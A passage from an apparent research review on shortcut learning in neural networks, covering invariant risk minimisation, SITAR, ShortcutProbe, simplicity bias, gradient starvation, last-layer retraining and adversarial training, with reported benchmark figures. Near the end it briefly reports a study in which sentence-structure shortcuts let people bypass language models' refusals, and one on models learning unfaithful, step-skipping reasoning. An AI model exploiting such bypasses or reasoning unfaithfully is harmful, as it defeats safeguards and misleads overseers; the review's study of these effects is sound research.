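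Every predictor in their comparison is a weighted sum of the two bits, so their published outputs convert directly into weights:

| Method | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The weights for ordinary training actually give a test loss of 0.30, which doesn't change the order. All three predictors assign the same class to every image, because the digit's weight is always the largest. They differ in how much the colour affects their confidence.

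IRMv1 fails here because its penalty only measures whether rescaling the predictions would help. Exact IRM also requires that no other function of Φ does better. IRMv1's weaker condition has two extra solutions that use the colour, and one of them has a lower training loss than the digit-only predictor. Collecting more environments of the same kind doesn't remove these solutions. For a fixed predictor, the condition is linear in the rate at which colour matches the label, so a predictor that satisfies it at two different rates satisfies it at all of them.

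The effect was weaker in real networks. On coloured digit images with these proportions, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss. The effect was clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately.

A large comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both worked on IRM, was also discouraging. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, they trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods, including IRM, on seven image datasets. Ordinary training, carefully implemented, did as well as the state of the art. On PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same classes, it averaged 85.7% accuracy on the unseen style, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier result. Part of that lead may come from using a larger network than most earlier work. Only the coloured digits were designed so that the environment affects the relation between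 image and label. In the other datasets, the environment mostly changes how the images look, so the comparison is better evidence about unfamiliar styles than about shortcuts.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. Choosing them by accuracy on held-out training data assumes that the test data will be similar, which is the assumption invariance learning is meant to avoid. Choosing them on test data uses information that isn't supposed to be available.

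Later researchers tried to fix the penalty. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes keeping a model's average output for each label the same across environments. On one version of the coloured digits, this gave a test loss of 0.29, compared with 0.47 for the better of two IRMv1 implementations and 0.73 for ordinary training. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extended IRM to data without labels. Two other methods from 2025 don't use environments and instead look for shortcuts in a network's latent space (its internal activations).

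### Adding noise where the label correlation is highest

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, assume that shortcuts occupy the latent dimensions most strongly correlated with the label. Their method, SITAR, uses a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. A penalty weighted by β encourages these numbers to vary independently, so that one might represent colour and others parts of a shape. For each batch of training images, the method then takes three steps:

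1. It calculates v_j, the absolute correlation between latent dimension j and the label.
2. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation αv_j to each dimension, where α sets the overall strength.
3. It trains the classifier to predict the label from the noisy version, with a consistency term, weighted by λ, that penalises the squared difference between its outputs on the clean and noisy versions.

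Pal and colleagues show that, for small α, the noise adds a penalty on the squared slope of the classifier's output along each dimension, weighted by α²v_j², plus a curvature term. They call this "targeted Jacobian regularization" because a table of these slopes is called a Jacobian. In a linear head, the slopes are the weights, so this is ridge regression with a separate penalty for each concept.

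On coloured digits, a β-VAE trained without labels had one dimension that had a correlation of 0.72 with the label, and changing it altered the digit's colour while mostly preserving its shape. SITAR's noise raised test accuracy from about 10% to between 65% and 70%. Equal noise on every dimension brought no improvement, which counts against the idea that uniform perturbation is enough, although equal noise is also stronger overall at any given α. SITAR's noise also had little effect without the consistency term, even though in theory the noise adds a penalty by itself.

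Pal and colleagues compared SITAR with Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a model once and then again with extra weight on the examples it got wrong. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender.

| Test | Ordinary training | JTT | SITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, no mismatched training images | 23.9% | 18.8% | 31.0% |
| CelebA, no mismatched training images | 27.5% | 26.3% | 58.9% |
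| Waterbirds, standard training set | 72.6% | 86.7% | 87.3% |
| CelebA, standard training set | 47.2% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

These are worst-group accuracies. The networks in the first two rows were trained on small images without pretraining, while those in the last two started from a pretrained ResNet-50, so only comparisons within a row are fair. Without mismatched images, SITAR greatly improved accuracy on CelebA but stayed well below chance on Waterbirds. Pal and colleagues attribute the Waterbirds result to the difficulty of isolating a whole background in a few dimensions. With mismatched images, SITAR did about as well as JTT. On tumour slides from two hospitals not seen in training, it reached 83.3%, compared with 81.6% for ordinary training, but its results varied by about two points between runs.

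SITAR doesn't need shortcut labels for training. In the pretrained experiments, however, the researchers chose among models by worst-group accuracy on validation data, as they did for the competing methods. Calculating that accuracy requires shortcut labels.

### When the core feature is the best predictor

The assumption behind SITAR looks risky if the core feature predicts the label better than the shortcut does. In the two-bit problem from Kamath and colleagues, for example, the digit has a correlation of 0.8 with the label across the two training environments and the colour has 0.55, so SITAR's rule would put more noise on the digit.

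Suppose each bit has its own latent dimension and a linear head minimises squared error. With α = 1 and no consistency term, the noise formula from the linear model gives weights of 0.41 on the digit and 0.28 on the colour. The colour's weight is then 69% of the digit's, up from 35% under ordinary training. Here the consistency term acts as more of the same noise, multiplying its variance by 1 + λ. Once λ exceeds about 2.3, the colour outweighs the digit, and the head follows the colour whenever the two disagree. Pal and colleagues got good results on coloured digits with α = 1 and λ set to 1, 5 or 10, so such values are not unusual.

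Their image experiments gave better results. They kept the digit matching the label 75% of the time and varied how often the colour matched the label in training. In the test images, the colour matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Colour matches label in training | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, SITAR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| 70% | 66.7% | 70.2% |
| 90% | 27.3% | 71.5% |
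| 100% | 0.0% | 70.3% |

In the second row the digit is the better predictor, and SITAR still improved test accuracy by 3.5 points. This is probably because colour fits into one latent dimension, while "five or above" depends on a combination of many shape dimensions, each only weakly correlated with the label. The paper doesn't give the correlations for this row, so this explanation is a guess. In the first row, where colour carries no information, SITAR lowered test accuracy by about four points.

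If that explanation is right, SITAR depends on the shortcut being concentrated in a few dimensions and the core feature being spread over many. That is plausible for digit shapes in a β-VAE, but the opposite could easily hold in a concept bottleneck model. If a network had one clean unit for "waterbird" and one for "water background", the bird unit would match the Waterbirds label every time and the background unit 95% of the time, so SITAR would add the most noise to the bird unit.

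### Finding shortcuts from a model's mistakes

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) uses a trained model's errors to locate the shortcut. Suppose the model labels both a waterbird on a lake and a landbird on a lake as waterbirds. Any feature that the two images' activations share and that leads to this label is probably a shortcut, in this case the water.

To find it, they take a probe set of images that the model hasn't seen and group images from different classes that get the same prediction. They then learn a matrix A whose K columns span a small subspace of the activations. The projection of an activation vector h onto this subspace is A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀh. Training adjusts A until the model's last layer, given only the projection, makes the same predictions as before for the correctly and incorrectly classified images. A further penalty keeps the projection close to h.

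Next, they retrain the last layer to minimise λL_ori/L_spu, where L_ori is the loss on the full activations and L_spu is the loss on the projections alone. Unlike concept erasure, this leaves the shortcut in the representation, but the new classifier should stop using it. A classifier that ignored the shortcut would be undecided about the projections, but the objective goes further and rewards confident mistakes on them, because these increase L_spu. The ordinary loss on the probe set has to limit this.

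The method assumes that the probe set contains images that expose the shortcut, and that any feature that leads to the same prediction for two classes is irrelevant to both. The second assumption can fail if a landbird looks like a waterbird, because the shared feature may then be the bird's shape.

Zheng and colleagues compared their method with the last-layer retraining method of Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson. Both methods used the same half of the validation data and no shortcut labels. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, with race and gender as shortcuts, and CivilComments contains online comments, in which mentions of identity groups are a shortcut for predicting toxicity.

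| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last-layer retraining | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 72.2% | 83.4% |
| CheXpert | 22.0% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| CivilComments | 58.5% | 76.6% | 79.9% |

The gain in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds comes almost entirely from the validation data. The validation set contains 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background, so the background doesn't help predict the bird type, and retraining the last layer on these images is enough to produce the gain. When Zheng and colleagues built the probe set from training images instead, there was hardly any improvement, since the model already classified most of them correctly.

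The CelebA results are better evidence for the method itself. The validation set has only 182 blond men against 2,874 blond women. Finding the shortcut subspace added 11 points over plain retraining. However, even a random subspace helped somewhat on CheXpert, so part of the benefit may come from the extra term in the objective, whether or not it targets the right features.

### What the data cannot identify

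Suppose every waterbird in a dataset appears on water and every landbird on land. Someone sorting birds by type and someone sorting pictures by habitat would then have the same images and labels, so a training procedure that uses only these will give them the same model. That model's answer for a picture of a waterbird in a forest will be wrong for one of them.

More images of the same kind would not help. Changing the correlation threshold would not help either, because a spurious correlation can be perfect, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes. Dividing the images into environments helps only if the correlation differs between them. If the background matched the bird equally often in every country, nothing in the data would lead IRM to reject it. In the model that Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed, core and spurious features relate to the label in the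 same mathematical form and differ only in how they behave across environments. Agents face the same problem when a proxy matches the intended goal in every training environment.

When the correlation is imperfect, the data may show which feature is spurious. In the standard Waterbirds training set, 240 mismatched images show that the bird predicts the label better than the background does, although ordinary training makes poor use of them. In the original coloured digits, colour matches the label more often than the digit does, so training on the pooled images favours colour, however many images there are. Only comparing the two environments shows that colour's link to the label is the unstable one.

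If the spurious feature tracks the label in all the data, choosing which concept to perturb requires information from outside the data. That information could come from a person who names the background as spurious, a new set of images that breaks the correlation, or an assumption about what shortcuts look like. SITAR relies on such an assumption, which is how it reached 70.3% on coloured digits when the colour matched every training label. The same assumption would make it the wrong method for sorting the images by colour.

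Uniform perturbation doesn't supply this kind of information, because the person sorting birds and the person sorting habitats would apply the same perturbation to the same network.

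## Which features networks encode and which they use

Concept perturbations act on concepts that a network already encodes. If a network labels birds by their backgrounds, perturbation training is more likely to help if the network has also learned to recognise the birds. Experiments from 2020 suggested that networks relying on an easy feature can learn almost nothing about a harder one. Experiments from 2022 found that they usually learn the harder feature but give it too little weight. These results are mostly compatible because they come from different conditions.

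### Simplicity bias

Ordinary training tends to find simple functions even when more complex ones fit the data equally well. To test how strong this simplicity bias can be, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features predict the label perfectly but differ in complexity (*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*). They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. The simplest feature needs one, while a "5-slab" feature, in which the two classes alternate along a line in five blocks, needs four.

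Researchers trained networks on one simple feature and many complex ones (5-slab features), then shuffled features between test examples to break their link with the label. Performance fell to chance when the simple feature was shuffled, but shuffling all the complex features changed neither performance nor the networks' confidence, even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. When the simple feature was missing from the training data, the networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so they had been capable of learning them.

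The pattern was the same for images with a handwritten 0 or 1 stacked on top of a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard architectures relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, distinguished the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

Making the simple feature less reliable did not always lead networks to use the complex ones. In one dataset, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature, now a 7-slab, predicted it perfectly. The networks still ignored the complex features and scored about 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a feature that explained them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* names such memorisation as one reason very large networks are prone to shortcuts.

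Shah and colleagues also tried adversarial training on these datasets. A network that used every feature would be much harder to attack, because an adversary would have to disturb many features. Adversarial training made the networks somewhat more robust, but only by combining several simple features, and the networks still ignored every complex one. This is evidence against the core-feature hypothesis when the core feature is complex, although the data were synthetic and the perturbations were applied to inputs rather than concepts.

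The theory covers small networks. Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer learns a simple feature and leaves the weights for a 3-slab feature close to their random starting values. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later rigorously defined this simplicity bias and established it more thoroughly for such networks.

### Gradient starvation

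One explanation for simplicity bias is that learning an easy feature removes the training signal for the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the theory for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on one image is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin in favour of the correct class. The image's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. At the start of training, p is about 0.5 for every image, so all features receive a strong gradient. Suppose the background is easier to learn than the bird, so its weight grows first and raises the margin on images where the background matches the bird. Once the margin reaches 3, 1 − p is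 only 0.047, and these images contribute less than a tenth of their original gradient to every feature, including the bird. If the background always matches, the gradient keeps shrinking towards zero and the bird's weight may never grow large.

Mismatched images change this considerably. Suppose the bird and the background are single numbers, each either +1 or −1, and the network has learned the best weight for the background while the bird's weight is still zero. If the background matches the bird in a fraction q of images, the remaining signal for the bird is 4q(1 − q) of what it was at the start. That is 19% when 95% of images match, 4% when 99% match and nothing when all match. In the 95% case, the mismatched 5% of images supply half of the remaining signal. A real network could memorise those images instead of learning the bird from them, as the networks with the noisy simple feature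 did.

Pezeshki and colleagues define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens with two slightly coupled features of unequal strength when the network trains with cross-entropy and weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights). The proof assumes a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its parameters.

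Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs. This discourages very large margins, so images continue to provide a training signal after the network has learned the easy feature. On the coloured digits from the previous section, it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, about the same as IRM, without needing separate environments. However, the researchers chose the settings for the coloured digits using the test environment, so that result shows what the method can achieve with access to test data. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%.

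The network trained with spectral decoupling still relied on colour. On blank images that contained only the colour, its accuracy was 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network's, while IRM's was close to chance. Spectral decoupling had made the network less confident about colour and taught it to use the digit's shape as well, which usually outweighed colour when both were present.

It also improved accuracy on adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs from 30.1% to 67.7%, although the network never trained on perturbed images. Pezeshki and colleagues attribute the gain to learning more features. An output penalty can also make gradient-based attacks less effective without making the network truly robust, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Even if their explanation is right, it shows that learning more features makes a network robust. The core-feature hypothesis needs robustness to make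 a network learn more features, and Shah and colleagues' adversarial training didn't have that effect.

### Predictivity and availability

A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract and use it. The more available feature can be the less predictive one, as when a large, colourful background predicts the label slightly less reliably than a small bird does.

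In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) compared colour, shape and texture in artificial images. Even in untrained networks, a linear probe could read colour most easily, then shape, then texture. When two of these features predicted the label equally well, training favoured the one that had been easier to read before training. The other sometimes became harder to read than it had been.

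Another experiment used a small network trained on strings of 32 binary digits. A hard feature, which required combining inputs nonlinearly, matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on an easy linear feature that matched only 80% of the time. The hard feature could be reliably decoded only when the network was using it, and more powerful nonlinear decoders did little better.

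Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and how available it is to the network. They generated data with a core feature that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more accurate, and made the shortcut more available by increasing its scale. They measured bias as how much more a model relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier did. Linear models showed little bias, but adding one nonlinear hidden layer produced it, and greater depth increased it.

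In their theory, a wide two-layer ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance from the decision boundary to each class's centre, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The less accurate feature therefore dominates if its scale is more than 1.24 times as large as the other's. The derivation uses several approximations, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the exact threshold.

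Hermann and colleagues found the same conflict in Waterbirds. Their ResNet-18 relied on the background more than its predictive value justified, and it classified birds on mismatched backgrounds more accurately when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. Similar changes affected networks pretrained on ImageNet.

Availability matters for uniform perturbation because a disturbance of fixed size affects a small-scale feature more, relative to its normal range, than a large-scale one. If the shortcut has the larger scale in the activations, uniform perturbation will mostly obscure the core feature and add to the existing bias. Whitening, which rescales activations so that every direction varies equally, would remove this difference in scale. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that whitening makes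 probes more robust, as this reasoning suggests.

The amount of training data can also affect which feature a model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest combined description of a rule and the labels it leaves unexplained. In Waterbirds, background alone leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty per label, or roughly 1,370 bits across the 4,795 training images. A perfect bird rule would therefore be worth learning if it took fewer than 1,370 extra bits to describe. More data increases the saving, unless the background always matches the label. The theory also implies that less data can sometimes help, because complicated but unreliable cues may then save fewer bits than they take to describe.

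### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues, whose grey-background test showed that shortcut-taking networks could still recognise birds, developed this finding into a method called deep feature reweighting. It has three steps:

1. Train the whole network normally on data with the spurious correlation.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Train a new linear layer on held-out data in which every group is the same size, with an l1 penalty that encourages it to ignore unhelpful activations.

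For Waterbirds, each balanced set contains 532 images. The researchers trained ten linear layers on different random balanced sets and averaged their weights. They compared the result with group DRO, which trains the entire network to reduce the loss on the worst-performing group and requires a group label for every training example.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
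| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

These are worst-group accuracies. The last two datasets contain text, and the network used on them was BERT, a language model from 2018. In MultiNLI the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is words such as "never". As worst-group accuracy improved, accuracy fell on data where the correlation still holds. On Waterbirds, average accuracy weighted to the training proportions dropped from 98.1% to 94.2%.

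Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's output scores on Waterbirds are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This is good evidence that the linear model from earlier reasonably approximates the last layer on this dataset. *Complexity Matters* (2024) likewise attributes the success of retraining to the network relying less on a separate subnetwork that carries the spurious feature.

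To compare their findings with Shah and colleagues', they repeated the stacked-image experiment with networks that had no pretraining. When the digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it completely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new linear layer could still recover the lower half of the image well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. With a correlation of 99% or 95%, even cars and trucks were almost as easy to recover as without a shortcut.

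In the image experiments, the networks therefore failed to encode the core feature when the shortcut was perfect and the core feature was much more complex. A few examples where the shortcut didn't predict the label were enough to prevent this failure, which fits the gradient calculation above. In the slab experiments, however, such examples didn't help when the core feature was hard enough to learn.

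### Where the encoded features come from

A follow-up, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), tested whether training methods designed to resist shortcuts improve a network's features or only its last layer. On Waterbirds, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, against 68.8% for ordinary training. With a new last layer on each network, group DRO had 90.0% and ordinary training 91.1%. Across six datasets, none of the special methods kept an advantage of more than one or two points. Their benefit came almost entirely from weighting existing features better.

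Much of the bird encoding comes from pretraining rather than from Waterbirds. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new last layer. Training the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this only to 92.9%. For ConvNext, a larger network, the increase was from 94% to 94.3%. Networks that started from random weights did much worse, and Izmailov and colleagues concluded that Waterbirds is a poor test of feature learning for pretrained models. Pretraining contributed less on CelebA, but still a lot. The best network without any CelebA training reached 88.3%, and the best with it reached 92.2%.

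Results on other datasets are less favourable. On satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use, the best network had only 50.6% accuracy in its worst region after retraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

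Retraining only the last layer also has a limited effect on ImageNet networks' preference for texture over shape. When the two conflicted, an ordinary ResNet-50 followed shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on images with their textures replaced, and this rose to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%. The frozen layers encoded some shape information, but training the whole network evidently added more or made it easier to use.

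*Freeze then Train* (2022) offers an explanation for when training damages the core encoding. A feature may leave some of the variation in a label unexplained, and ordinary training learns the core feature well only if this noise is much smaller for the core feature than for the spurious one. In experiments on stacked images, training improved the results of later last-layer retraining when the core feature was less noisy than the spurious one, and harmed them when it was noisier. A core feature is also harder to amplify through retraining when it makes up only a small part of the representation.

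Perturbation training could create the same problem if it obscures the core concept more than the spurious one and the earlier layers are free to adapt. Izmailov and colleagues saw something similar on Waterbirds, where training on images with a random block erased lowered worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. They suggest that a block is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background, which would encourage the network to focus on the background. However, decoding accuracy for the background rose only from 91.4% to 91.8%, which is within the variation between runs.

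### Newer models

An image model's architecture seems to matter less than its pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues compared 78 models on Waterbirds and saw no qualitative difference between vision transformers and convolutional networks. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) measured simplicity bias in larger image models and found that classifying unfamiliar kinds of images and resisting adversarial perturbations benefit from different amounts of it, so a change that improves one may not improve the other.

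Language models still take shortcuts too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that they rely on correlations between sentence structure and subject area, and that people can exploit this to bypass a model's refusals. The study did not cover reasoning models. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models to write out the steps of arithmetic problems. Certain values of one number in a problem allowed a shortcut to the answer, and the models skipped steps more often on problems with those values throughout training.

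These two studies measured reliance, and they don't establish whether the models also encoded the better feature. Encoding can also be hard to measure in large models. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) used probes to test whether vision-language models encode facts about diagrams, such as the colour of a node labelled A. Some probes reached 100% accuracy on certain patches of the image by reading the local colour, without identifying which node was A. The researchers had to add diagrams with no node A to prevent this.

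The 2020 results therefore still accurately describe networks trained from scratch on data with a perfect, simple shortcut or a very difficult core feature. The last-layer results are a better guide to pretrained image classifiers. It is less certain that they carry over to current language models, because the text results above come from BERT, which is far smaller.

### What this means for concept perturbation

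If a network encodes the core feature well, as pretrained networks do on Waterbirds, a small change to the head may be enough to reduce its reliance on the spurious feature. Training on a few hundred balanced images can produce that change, and perturbing only a clean background direction could too. Uniform perturbation is riskier here, because in the linear model it increased relative reliance on the background exactly when the network encoded the bird well.

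If the core feature is missing or weak, perturbing the existing concepts cannot supply it. When the layers before the perturbation are frozen, training can't add information about the bird to the activations h, which are the head's only input at test time. Training on perturbed versions of h changes only how the head weighs the information already there. The accuracy of a head trained on balanced data is therefore an approximate upper limit for any perturbation method that changes only the head. The limit is approximate because a head trained on 532 images may not be the best possible one.

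If the earlier layers can also change, they may learn the core feature, the bird, from the images during perturbation training. Perturbing the background would help, because images whose background matches the bird would no longer all be easy to classify, so the model would still have a training signal for the bird. Uniform perturbation also keeps images difficult, but it perturbs the bird too, and a weakly encoded bird is easier to obscure than the background.

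Retraining the last layer on balanced data, both before and after perturbation training, would help distinguish these outcomes. If perturbation training changes worst-group accuracy without last-layer retraining but not with it, the perturbation has only redistributed weight among existing features. If the retrained accuracy falls, the network has lost usable information about the core feature, and its reliance on the shortcut will be harder to remove. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Izmailov and colleagues varied weight decay on CelebA, the network trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before last-layer retraining, about five points below the best, and the highest afterwards.

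## Tests on image classifiers

Image classifiers are well suited to testing the two hypotheses because researchers can change a picture's background and count how many answers change. Studies have perturbed the pixels, the internal variables of an image-generating network, or a layer in which each unit stands for a named concept. Some measure only stability, meaning whether answers survive a given perturbation, while others measure reliance on a spurious feature. A network can become much more stable without relying any less on the background.

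### Perturbing pixels

Moayeri and colleagues made the most thorough measurements of reliance, to test whether their theorem about linear models also describes real networks. They used twenty ImageNet classifiers that other researchers had trained against pixel perturbations: ten ResNet-18s and ten larger ResNet-50s. Half were trained with l2 budgets between 0.25 and 5, and half with l-infinity budgets between 0.5/255 and 8/255, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. During training, the adversary altered each image in three small steps.

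This kind of training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. A standard ResNet-50 labels 75.8% of ImageNet test images correctly, while one trained with the largest l2 budget labels 56.1% correctly. A low score on unusual images doesn't prove that a network relies more on shortcuts, since the network may just be less accurate in general.

To allow for this, Moayeri and colleagues compared how accuracy fell on two other test sets. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other corruptions to ImageNet pictures, which degrades both object and background but leaves the correlation between them intact. ObjectNet contains household objects photographed in people's homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was about the same for every network. The same ratio for ObjectNet was lower in adversarially trained networks, so they lost more accuracy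 than their general weakness would predict, but only when the usual context was missing. This suggests that they rely more on context. However, ObjectNet also changes rotation and viewpoint, and a network with a poor representation of chairs would struggle to recognize one lying on its side, whatever the background.

A cleaner test is ImageNet-9, a dataset from *Noise or Signal* (2020) that groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones and pastes objects onto new backgrounds. In one version, the new background comes from another picture of the same class, and in the other, it comes from a picture chosen at random. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Nine of the ten l2 networks had a larger gap than the standard networks, as did five of the ten l-infinity networks. With random backgrounds, the ResNet-50 with an l2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of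 the accuracy it had with same-class backgrounds, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

Five out of ten is what we would expect by chance, so the count is evidence only about l2 training. Waterbirds showed a similar split: all ten l2 networks and six of the ten l-infinity networks lost more accuracy than their standard counterparts when the background didn't match the bird. On both datasets, the gaps grew almost steadily with the budget. This trend is better evidence than the counts, because networks that share an architecture and a training recipe are not independent trials.

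Accuracy is still a possible confounder. *Noise or Signal* reports that more accurate models tend to depend on backgrounds less, so the robust networks might have larger gaps simply because they are less accurate. Comparing networks of equal accuracy would settle this. The collection contains a suitable pair, the ResNet-50 with an l2 budget of 1 (70.4% on ImageNet) and the standard ResNet-18 (69.8%), but the published counts don't pair networks by accuracy. Even if lower accuracy explained the whole increase, the results would not support the core-feature hypothesis, which predicts that the gap should shrink.

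In the Waterbirds test, Moayeri and colleagues froze each network's adversarially trained layers and trained a new last layer on ordinary, unperturbed Waterbirds images. The perturbations could therefore affect only what the network encoded, not how the last layer weighed it. A larger gap means that the frozen layers made the background easier to use relative to the bird. In the linear model, the last layer likewise relies more on the background when the activations encode the bird with more error. Training another last layer on balanced images would have shown whether information about the bird was missing or was outweighed by the background.

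A third kind of test adds noise to one region of the picture and measures how much accuracy falls. On RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, adversarial training under either the l2 or the l-infinity norm made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background. On a version of ImageNet with all 1,000 classes, only l2 training had this effect. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that with 1,000 classes, a smaller change is enough to make a background resemble that of a wrong class. The background would then count as a small-scale feature, which in their theory is ignored by networks trained under the l-infinity norm. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs to be tested separately.

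They repeated the tests on 21 more networks with six other architectures and found broadly the same pattern. In a wider ResNet-50 trained with an l2 budget of 5, the ImageNet-9 background gap was 50% larger than in the standard version. Some l-infinity networks had smaller gaps than the standard ones, perhaps partly because a network with low accuracy has less accuracy to lose. Synthetic experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that some of the reduction could be real, but they don't establish this for photographs.

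Later work on ImageNet suggests that reliance on spurious features depends more on the training data than on the training method. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, all showing the feature without the class it usually accompanies. These features heavily influenced every classifier trained only on the standard ImageNet set. The researchers had found the features by examining an adversarially robust network. The same features misled the other classifiers, so robust training had not given that network a different set of cues. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k collection reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Corner Cases* (2025) describes another study, which ranked ImageNet pictures by their spurious cues and also concluded that the data influences reliance more than the training method does.

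### When a shortcut is hard to disturb

One experiment shows directly why robustness and reliance on core features do not always occur together. Moayeri and colleagues added a colour cue to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They raised the red channel by 0.25 in most images from the first five classes and the green channel by the same amount in most images from the other five. They then trained ResNet-18s in the standard way and attacked them on test images that kept the cue.

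The stronger the correlation between colour and class, the more accurate the networks were under attack. The accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. The same happened when brightness was the cue. In a related test, networks were fine-tuned on one of the two versions of ImageNet-9 and attacked on that version. Nearly all of them gained more accuracy from informative backgrounds under attack than on clean images.

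The size of the colour shift probably explains the first result. The largest l-infinity budget among the twenty networks was 8/255, or about 0.03, which is too small to undo a shift of 0.25 across a whole image. An attack of that size can more easily disturb the fine details that distinguish a cat from a dog. An adversary with a small budget can therefore barely change a large, simple shortcut. This contradicts the claim that adversarial weakness always comes from spurious correlations, although some spurious cues may well be easy to attack.

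Perturbations can even transmit a shortcut. In the counterfactual study by Sadiku and colleagues, some networks trained on adversarially altered images with randomly chosen target labels. The original images no longer predicted the labels, so the networks had to learn from the alterations. They learned to classify unaltered images fairly well, but they also picked up the shortcut. On a dataset of big and small dogs, with indoor or outdoor settings as the spurious cue, their worst-group accuracy was between 56.1% and 57.5%, compared with 65.6% for standard training. Average accuracy fell by only four or five points. Ordinary adversarial training differs from this experiment because it keeps the true label, but the result shows that an attack on a classifier can contain the same shortcuts as the classifier.

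Pixel perturbations helped in one case. In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) coloured handwritten digits so that each digit usually had its own colour in training but a random colour in testing. Networks trained against l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.1 did better on the test digits than standard networks. Gowal and colleagues explain that such perturbations slightly vary the colours in this dataset.

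This fits the condition from the linear model, where l-infinity training favours the feature with the larger scale after accounting for the correlation. A digit's outline has high contrast and survives a change of 0.1, while the same change can make one colour resemble another. On ImageNet, the background covers much of the picture and the distinguishing parts of the object may be small. The result of pixel training therefore depends on which feature a perturbation within the budget can disrupt, and on a new dataset that may not be the shortcut.

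### Perturbing a generator's variables

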